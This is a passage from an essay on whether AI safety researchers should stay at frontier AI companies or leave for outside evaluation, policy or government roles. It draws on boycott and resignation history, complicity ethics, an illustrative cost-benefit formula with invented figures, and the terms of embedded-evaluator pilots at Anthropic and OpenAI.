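The 171 cases behind the 4% figure include threats that nobody carried out, so it is not the success rate of actual boycotts. Parties may also be more likely to boycott elections they expect to lose, in which case some would have done badly anyway. Caracas Chronicles' *On Boycotts, Futility, and Playing Checkers while G2 Plays Chess* (2018) denies that academic research has shown boycotts to be futile, and says this belief makes it easy for a government to divide its opponents. The political scientist Judith Kelley (2011) calls the consequences of boycotts for democratisation complex.

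Taking part can also fail. Before Egypt's 2010 election, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) called a boycott "the least bad option available", because opposition leaders feared that taking part would make the regime look legitimate and gain them nothing. The Muslim Brotherhood took part anyway, won no seats in the first round and withdrew from the second. Safety staff who improve a company's reputation but lose every argument inside it are in much the same position.

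Frankel's examples are still good evidence that a boycott by itself seldom changes who governs. They are weaker evidence on whether it changes what happens to the country, since he mostly asks whether the boycotting party gained.

### Breaking a quorum

Legislators in Moldova and Turkey blocked presidential candidates by staying away from the vote, but only until an election changed parliament's membership. In 2000, Moldova's opposition used a quorum rule to block four attempts to elect a Communist president. The country then held new parliamentary elections, and the Communists won enough seats to install their candidate. In Turkey, a secular party blocked a candidate three times. The party fell from 178 seats to 112 at the next election, and the new parliament elected the candidate.

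Democrats in the Texas House of Representatives tried the same tactic in August 2025. Republicans wanted to redraw the state's electoral map to gain five seats in the US Congress. The House needs 100 of its 150 members present to conduct business, and Republicans held 88 seats, according to CBS News' *Texas House Democrats return to Austin as Republicans resume redistricting effort*. So at least 51 of the 62 Democrats had to stay away for the tactic to work.

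More than 50 Texas House Democrats left the state to block a redistricting map. The Texas Tribune's *Texas House Democrats return to Capitol, ending walkout over redistricting plan* (2025) reports that attendance hovered around 95, too few for a quorum, and the session ended early without passing the map. Governor Greg Abbott immediately called another session with almost the same agenda. After two weeks, about two dozen Democrats returned, enough to restore the quorum, though some colleagues wanted to hold out. The legislature adopted the map soon afterwards.

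Republicans had civil arrest warrants issued for the members whose absence caused the delay, and a House committee later fined each of them $8,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas Supreme Court rejects Greg Abbott request to oust Democrats*. Abbott also asked the state's Supreme Court to remove the Democratic leader, Gene Wu, from office, and the attorney general asked it to remove 13 members. Kupfer (2026) reports in *Texas Supreme Court rejects attempt to expel Democrats for blocking gerrymander* that the court refused because political pressure had already restored the quorum.

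Wu said the walkout had rallied Democrats across the country, while a leading Republican said the Democrats had lost any leverage they once had. California redrew its map to favour Democrats, but *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a response to the Republican plans in Texas, which might have provoked it without a walkout. *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Republicans won only one of their five target seats in Texas in the November 2026 elections and lost two they already held. *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short* (Birenbaum, 2026) explains that the map fell short because of a Democratic wave across the state. The walkout delayed the map and drew attention to it, but probably contributed little to the result.

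A walkout is more likely to succeed when the other side is running out of time. In 2020, Republican senators in Oregon left the capitol near the end of a short session, and a climate bill failed. The governor then limited emissions by executive order. In 2022, voters approved a rule that bars legislators with ten unexcused absences from serving the next term.

AI companies have no quorum rule, but a launch may depend on a few people's skills or on a safety lead's approval. If those people refuse together, they can stop it for a while, as the four reformers could. They are in a weaker position than the Texas Democrats, though, because a company can hire other people, give the work to AI agents or change whose approval it needs, while Abbott could not appoint new Democrats to fill the empty seats.

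### When officials resign

Officials are a closer match for researchers, since they work for the institution they object to and it can usually replace them. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening.

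Nixon replaced the officials who resigned with almost no difficulty, but their resignations still badly damaged him. The public was furious, Congress began to consider impeachment, and within two weeks Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. He resigned the following August. People could see what Richardson had refused to do, and Congress and the courts had the power to act on it.

Many resignations achieve much less. Robin Cook resigned from the British cabinet in March 2003 over the coming invasion of Iraq. His speech was widely admired, but Parliament approved the war the next day.

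Officials who resign seldom make their reasons public. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found that fewer than one in ten of the senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970 protested openly. British ministers did so more often, partly because they kept their seats in Parliament, where they could still speak. A researcher with a job waiting at an outside evaluator has a similar advantage.

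Threats to resign can work for officials too. In 2004, leaders of the US Justice Department and the FBI prepared to resign over a secret surveillance programme, and President Bush agreed to change it. In January 2021, President Trump considered appointing an acting attorney general who would help him contest his election defeat. The department's senior officials said they would all resign if he did, and he dropped the plan. He had a replacement ready for one person but not for the whole leadership. Like the OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return, these officials wanted something that a single decision could grant.

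These cases are all famous because something dramatic happened, so we can't use them to estimate how often resignations or threats to resign succeed. They do suggest that an official who resigns alone needs an audience that has power, and that a group threatening to leave needs to be hard to replace all at once.

### The lesser evil

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, attacked the argument for staying in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). After the war, many people who had served the regime said they had kept their jobs to prevent something worse. They accused those who had withdrawn from public life of caring only about their own souls.

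Arendt replied that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." The regime also used the argument. It introduced measures against Jews gradually, and people went along with each one because they thought refusing would make matters worse, until there was nothing worse left to prevent. Arendt also observed that this defence came mostly from civil servants whose expertise the regime needed, and generally not from those who had conspired against Hitler.

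Some of the accused said that somebody else would have done it if they had not. Arendt accepted that a bureaucracy treats every individual as expendable, but a court tries a person and can ask why that person became or remained a cog in it. She also argued that rulers are helpless without the support of those who seem merely to obey them, so rulers may be unable to do without these people as a group even if they could replace any one of them.

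Arendt defended withdrawal mainly as a matter of conscience rather than by its results. Those who refused to take part had decided that they could not live with themselves otherwise, much as George could not accept the weapons job. When others called them irresponsible, she answered that people without any power cannot be responsible for the world. This excuse applies to a researcher whom everyone ignores, but not to one who could install a useful safeguard.

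Most of Arendt's argument concerns totalitarian states, where almost any public job implicated its holder in the regime's crimes. AI companies, by contrast, operate in countries with courts and a free press, and their employees can quit. Arendt also conceded that staying might have made political sense if insiders had tried to overthrow Hitler early on, so her objection was partly to people who used the argument for staying without attempting anything.

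Her warning about small steps still applies to a researcher, who might accept a shorter safety test, then a weaker one, and then a launch with no test, because each change looks too minor to resign over. The researcher might notice the problem by comparing the company's conduct with a list of red lines written on the first day, but will not notice it by comparing each month with the last.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin are more sympathetic to people who stay. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they treat complicity as a matter of degree. It means contributing causally to a wrong that someone else commits, as their later précis explains. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for blame, which in simpler letters is

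blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

R is the person's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew what they were contributing to. B is how bad the wrong is, C is how much they contributed, and S is how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 1, and a company is doing something seriously wrong, so B is 0.8. Two of its researchers act freely and know the facts, so R is 1 for both. A safety researcher who contributes a little (C = 0.1) and doesn't share the company's aim scores 0.08. A capabilities researcher who contributes more (C = 0.3) and half shares the aim scores 0.24 + 0.5, or 0.74. These numbers are invented, and the formula can't supply real ones. It also assumes that someone is doing wrong. Amodei would say that Anthropic is not, and if he is right, its researchers have no wrongdoing to be complicit in.

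Only C changes if a researcher could be replaced. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if, in every similar situation, the wrong could not have happened without it. A back-up assassin is only potentially essential, because the first one might have succeeded alone. Likewise, if the company could easily replace a researcher, their contribution is smaller but not zero.

Being partly to blame does not settle what to do. Lepora and Goodin conclude that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", though they would still call the lesser evil an evil. Their book's abstract says complicity might be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. A researcher who could do equally useful safety work at METR does not meet that strict condition, because staying at a frontier company is not the only way to do that work.

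One of their main cases is the Rwandan refugee camps of 1994. People who had carried out the genocide controlled the camps and took some of the aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left that November, while other sections stayed for a time and other agencies went on helping the refugees. The French doctors stopped contributing to the harm, but the killers still controlled the camps. Those who stayed could treat people who needed a doctor, which is a clearer benefit than most AI researchers can cite for staying in their field.

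### A share of power or an amount of work

Political power is largely a matter of shares. If four reformers on a nine-seat council give up their votes, the other five members have all the council's power. Research is cumulative, with each researcher adding to the total, so when one leaves AI there may be slightly less power for anyone to have. The argument "If you leave, others will have the power" is therefore only partly true of AI.

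Elections also don't depend on the skills of the people who boycott them. Egypt could hold its vote without the Muslim Brotherhood, but an AI project may be unable to continue without the engineer who built its training system. The civil servants Arendt described were in a similar position to that engineer. As AI agents take over more of the research, a walkout will become more like an election boycott, because the work will depend less on the people who leave.

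The biggest difference is that capabilities researchers make models more powerful even if they lose every argument about how to do it. A councillor who loses every vote for a year does little harm, beyond perhaps making the council look more respectable. For staying to be worthwhile, the good a researcher does through influence has to outweigh the harm done by their work.

In one respect, though, people have more reason to stay in AI than in politics. Iraq's Sunni parties could correct their mistake 11 months later, but a researcher who resigns may find it hard to return. If AI is developing as fast as METR's evidence suggests, the important decisions may come before they get another chance.

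The comparison therefore works best for people whose main job is to make or shape decisions. If one of a company's five launch reviewers resigns, the company will fill the place, and the new reviewer may be less careful. A concerned reviewer has the same reason to stay as a reformer on the council, as long as the votes are sometimes close. The comparison works worst for people who only train models, because they have no vote to give up and their leaving reduces the amount of work done by at least a little.

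Many senior researchers both improve models and help decide whether to release them, like a council member who votes on a tunnel project and also helps dig the tunnel. A researcher who spends four days a week on the models and one on release decisions could ask to move to safety work and keep their part in the decisions. If the company refuses, they have to judge whether one day of influence justifies four days of improving models.

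Someone who quits an AI company to help write AI legislation, or to evaluate models from outside, is still taking part in the same political struggle. Taken literally, the advice to stay engaged in politics supports leaving for such work at least as well as it supports keeping a job at Anthropic or OpenAI.

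## Weighing the effects for a particular researcher

A researcher choosing between a frontier company and an outside job has to set all these effects against each other. One way is to measure each effect in the same unit, such as a small fixed change in the chance of a catastrophe, and add them up. Staying is then the better choice if

S + V − A − L > O + W,

where

- S is the safety work the researcher does at the company beyond what a replacement would do;
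- V is their influence on the company's decisions, again beyond a replacement's;
- A is the harm they do by speeding up AI, after subtracting what a replacement would have done anyway;
- L is the harm they do by lending the company credibility;
- O is the good they would do in the best outside job, beyond what the next candidate for it would do;
- W is the value of the public warning they could give by leaving.

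O needs the same correction as S, which is to subtract what a replacement would have done. Researchers who make this correction for their work at the company but not for their work at METR will be biased towards leaving. The comparison also applies only to a researcher acting alone, so a joint walkout would need a separate calculation.

### Three invented cases

Suppose three people at the same company estimate what they would achieve over the next two years. All the figures are invented.

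| Researcher | S | V | A | L | Staying | O | W | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alignment researcher | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Senior manager | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The pretraining researcher should leave, and a modest change to any one figure doesn't alter that. Even if a replacement would do exactly the same work, making A zero, staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth 3. Leaving AI altogether and saying nothing is worth zero, which is also better than the −2 from staying.

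The answer changes if the researcher thinks faster progress at this company is good enough to put A below −2. Someone might believe this because they trust the company far more than its rivals. 80,000 Hours mentions another possible reason, which is that computing power keeps accumulating while researchers hold back, so a slowdown now could lead to faster and more dangerous progress later. OpenAI has used a similar argument for moving quickly, but 80,000 Hours thinks Sam Altman's efforts to expand the supply of computing power undermine it.

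The alignment researcher should stay, but only by a small margin. Leaving would be better if O rose from 3 to 5 or if S fell from 5 to 3. Advisers disagree about S. 80,000 Hours says safety jobs can be very hard to fill, whereas *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that far more people want them than the companies can hire, and that the next candidate may be nearly as good. Both could be right if there are many applicants but few excellent ones. The researcher could ask the hiring manager how long the post was empty and how close the runner-up came.

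S can also disappear after the researcher joins, if a manager moves them from alignment to product work. They then have the same problem as the pretraining researcher. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for jobs in reducing catastrophic risk to try out for other roles.

The manager should leave unless V is above 10. V is the hardest figure in the table to estimate, and the one a manager is most likely to overestimate, because a high value is flattering. A manager could list the decisions from the past year that would have gone the other way without them, and ask a colleague who has left the company to check the list. If the list shows only that the manager delayed one launch and had several good meetings, V is probably below 10.

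Every figure is a guess, so the size of the gap matters as well as its direction. If each figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the pretraining researcher has about a 98% chance of being right to leave, and the manager has a 95% chance. The alignment researcher has only about a 66% chance of being right to stay. If the manager's estimate of V is much rougher than the others, with an error whose standard deviation is 4, the manager's chance of being right falls to about 81%.

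### What an outside job can offer

Outside evaluators used to spend much of their time testing finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage while only its developer's staff are using it. The danger also depends on how well the developer monitors the model and what it does about bad behaviour, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

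Access has improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. But METR could publish non-public information only if the companies approved it.

The main options differ roughly as follows:

| Employer | Access to unreleased models | Independence | Pay |
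|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Usually the best | Low, since the company directs the work and staff often own its shares | Highest |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | Higher, but the company may control access and redact reports | Usually lower |
| Government institute | Mostly by agreement with companies | Answers to a government instead of a company | Lower |
| Policy group | Usually little | Free to criticise companies, but dependent on funders | Usually lower |
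| University | Usually little | Greatest freedom to choose questions | Low, especially for doctoral students |

Poor access to a company's models hinders research on how that company trains them, but not drafting a law or developing a theory. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned, and the companies adopted the idea later. One commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* thought company equipment helped with large experiments but did little for small ones. Another asked why so many outside groups do the same kind of research as the companies. If a researcher would leave only to do similar research outside, O may be small.

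Government institutes struggle to recruit because they can't match company salaries, according to 80,000 Hours. An applicant would earn less there, but the difficulty of recruiting tends to raise O, since the next candidate may be much weaker. Jade Leung, for example, led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and few people could bring the same knowledge of a frontier company to that job.

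Outside evaluators have more money than they used to. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If such organisations now need qualified people more than money, O is higher for an experienced researcher.

### Joe Benton's move

Benton gave up a place on Anthropic's safety team for one of these jobs. He thinks holding AI progress at its present pace is technically possible, but that companies lack the political will and legal cover to do it. He doubts the political will can develop while outsiders can't see frontier AI work. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing".

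He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, to report near misses as well as accidents, and to let independent assessors check their safety practices against minimum standards. By joining METR, he hopes to help show that such checks are possible. If he succeeds, O includes helping to slow every company, which is more than most safety researchers can do inside one.

His time at Anthropic should also make him harder for METR to replace than a newcomer would be. But Anthropic's safety team lost an experienced member when he moved, and S may have been high for him too. Benton doesn't try to quantify the gain to METR or the loss to Anthropic, and outsiders can't do it for him.

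METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much difference one person can make in such a job. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews at the company. One more full-time person would have enlarged that effort by 40%, which is more difference than an extra researcher usually makes at a company with thousands of staff.

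However, a larger team would not necessarily have told the public more, because Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and it means that an outsider who published everything could also add to A. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, so readers at least know that they must take some of the evidence on trust.

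### Assessors who work inside the companies

METR staff began working inside Anthropic in August 2026. Anthropic announced the arrangement that October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outsiders deep access and lets them report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to having examiners work inside banks.

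OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* make clear:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
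|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact set categories of information but has no veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

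Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

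A limit on reporting conversations matters most for someone hoping to replace an insider's knowledge. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The two OpenAI employees who warned their executives about weak monitoring might also have told an assessor, but the assessor would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence to report it.

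Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Someone who left OpenAI for such a job might still be improving OpenAI's models, so they should subtract something for acceleration when estimating O.

The estimated benefit of working as an embedded evaluator may need to be lowered again to account for the credibility the role could lend a company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. On this view, embedded evaluators could reassure the public without being able to stop anything. Apollo Research shares part of this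 concern, and warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the practice may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

Gyges is right that METR is not a regulator, but a check can be useful without the power to give orders. METR published the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and NPR reports that it prompted calls for new regulation. Embedded assessors raise O for anyone thinking of leaving, particularly at Anthropic, where they see the most. Those at OpenAI have not yet had time to show what they can achieve. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. If governments required access by law, a company could no longer withdraw it, and O would rise further.

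### Whether to wait

Some of the uncertainty in the sum is easy to remove. Suppose the alignment researcher's O is equally likely to be 1 or 5, which gives the average of 3 in the table. They can find out which it is by applying for outside jobs before resigning. If it is 5, they leave. If it is 1, they stay, which is worth 4. This plan is worth 4.5 on average, compared with 4 for staying without looking.

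The manager can learn about V only by staying. Suppose a launch decision in six months will show whether the executives listen. V has a one-in-three chance of being 14 and a two-in-three chance of being 2, so its average is still 6. If V is 14, staying is worth 10, and if it is 2, the manager leaves and gets 6. Waiting is therefore worth about 7.3 on average, more than the 6 from leaving at once.

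But the warning may lose value during those six months. If it loses half, leaving later is worth 4 instead of 6, and waiting no longer has an advantage, even before counting any harm the manager does in the meantime. Waiting also achieves nothing if the manager explains away a bad result, so it helps to write down beforehand what would count as one.

A warning tends to become more convincing as evidence builds up, but people have less time to act on it. Suppose a warning today would persuade one official in five, while a warning next year would persuade three in five. If only a quarter of the useful measures will still be possible by then, the early warning achieves 20% of what it would if every official believed it today, and the later one achieves 15%. The best time is often shortly before a decision that the warning could change, such as a launch or a vote on a law.

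A researcher can resign and warn the public at different times. Benton left first and published his reasons two weeks later. A former employee can also speak years afterwards, though what they know about the company will be out of date. A public accusation is harder to undo than a quiet exit. A researcher can stay now and leave later, but may not get the old job back after leaving. This is a reason to delay when the expected effects of leaving and staying are close.

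Researchers can also make a later move into government or evaluation easier. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess, and 80,000 Hours warns that governments and evaluators may worry about an applicant's remaining shares. Someone who might want such a job could sell their shares early where the company allows it. OpenAI's terms for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, so anyone hoping to move back and forth between companies and evaluators should read the rules before resigning.

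The case against a long wait is that the job may soon matter less. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Bot Mutiny explains that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the earlier pace in the past year. A researcher who takes a year to decide may therefore find the job transformed. The speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, so the job may change less at other companies.

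Automation can reduce the value of outside work too, so it won't necessarily favour leaving. Suppose AI takes over half of the alignment researcher's work, so S falls to 2.5 and A to 0.5. Staying is then worth 2, and leaving for a job that AI has not affected is still worth 3. If AI halves the value of the outside job as well, leaving is worth only 1.5 and the researcher should stay. People will probably keep their influence longest where others need a human to take responsibility, such as approving a launch, testifying to a legislature or signing an independent assessment. Researchers who mainly write code have more reason to decide soon.

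### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on frontier companies as "it's complicated". As a rule of thumb, it advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. It would apply the rule to business, marketing and communications jobs as well as to capabilities research, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company. It guesses that protecting models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company.

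It also advises people not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture, and to treat any such change as a bonus. That counts against staying for a manager whose whole case depends on V. But 80,000 Hours' newer advice gives an example of influence from inside. OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and the company responded with clarifications and commitments.

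Some people recommend taking a mildly harmful job early in a career for the skills and contacts. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The adviser reasoned that one more person would add only one part in 6,000 to capabilities research, while what they learned could benefit safety much more. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical conduct. The adviser also counted all researchers equally, but someone good enough to become a leader in AI safety is unlikely to be an average capabilities researcher in the meantime.

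The case for building up skills has weakened over time. 80,000 Hours last made substantial changes to its main guide in August 2024, when it thought the companies might succeed in building highly powerful general AI "in the next few decades". Spending three years learning is reasonable for a graduate with 20 years ahead of them, but three years is a long time if influence may disappear soon, as 80,000 Hours now tells company staff.

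Advisers disagree mostly because they put different numbers into the same sum. Elmore puts V close to zero and both L and W high, while 80,000 Hours thinks S can be very large in a few safety jobs. Carlsmith judges a person's work separately from the employer's, so he thinks S can justify a job even at a harmful company. A researcher can ask which figure each adviser would change and whether that change fits their own job, without having to decide which adviser is wisest.

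### Integrity and complicity

George, the chemist who refused to work on weapons, would have objected to weighing the effects at all. That method leaves out the fact that you are helping to build something you think may kill everyone, and that you would share the blame if it did. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* raises the same concern, and says it is reasonable to feel bad about working at a company that builds such technology, even in a job that promotes safety.

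Williams objected that a person's deepest commitments are not just one more quantity for a large enough benefit to outweigh. Adding a penalty for complicity to the left-hand side would make leaving better for the alignment researcher if the penalty were above 1, but it would still treat those commitments as a quantity to be outweighed.

A researcher can respect the objection by applying it before doing the sum. Someone who believes it is wrong to make AI more powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe can rule out pretraining regardless of the result, then use the sum to compare the jobs they find acceptable, perhaps alignment research at the company and evaluation at METR. Someone who believes it is wrong to work for such a company at all needs the sum only to choose between outside jobs.

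A consequentialist could reply that these scruples may harm other people. If the alignment researcher's S were 50 instead of 5, staying would be worth 49 and leaving 3, and refusing to stay would expose everyone to a danger that the researcher could have reduced. This argument is powerful when the figures are reliable. In the table, though, the alignment researcher's advantage from staying is only 1, and with a standard deviation of 1 in each figure, the typical error in the comparison is about 2.4. When the two options are this close, a researcher who feels unable to go on working there gives up very little by resigning, as far as anyone can tell.
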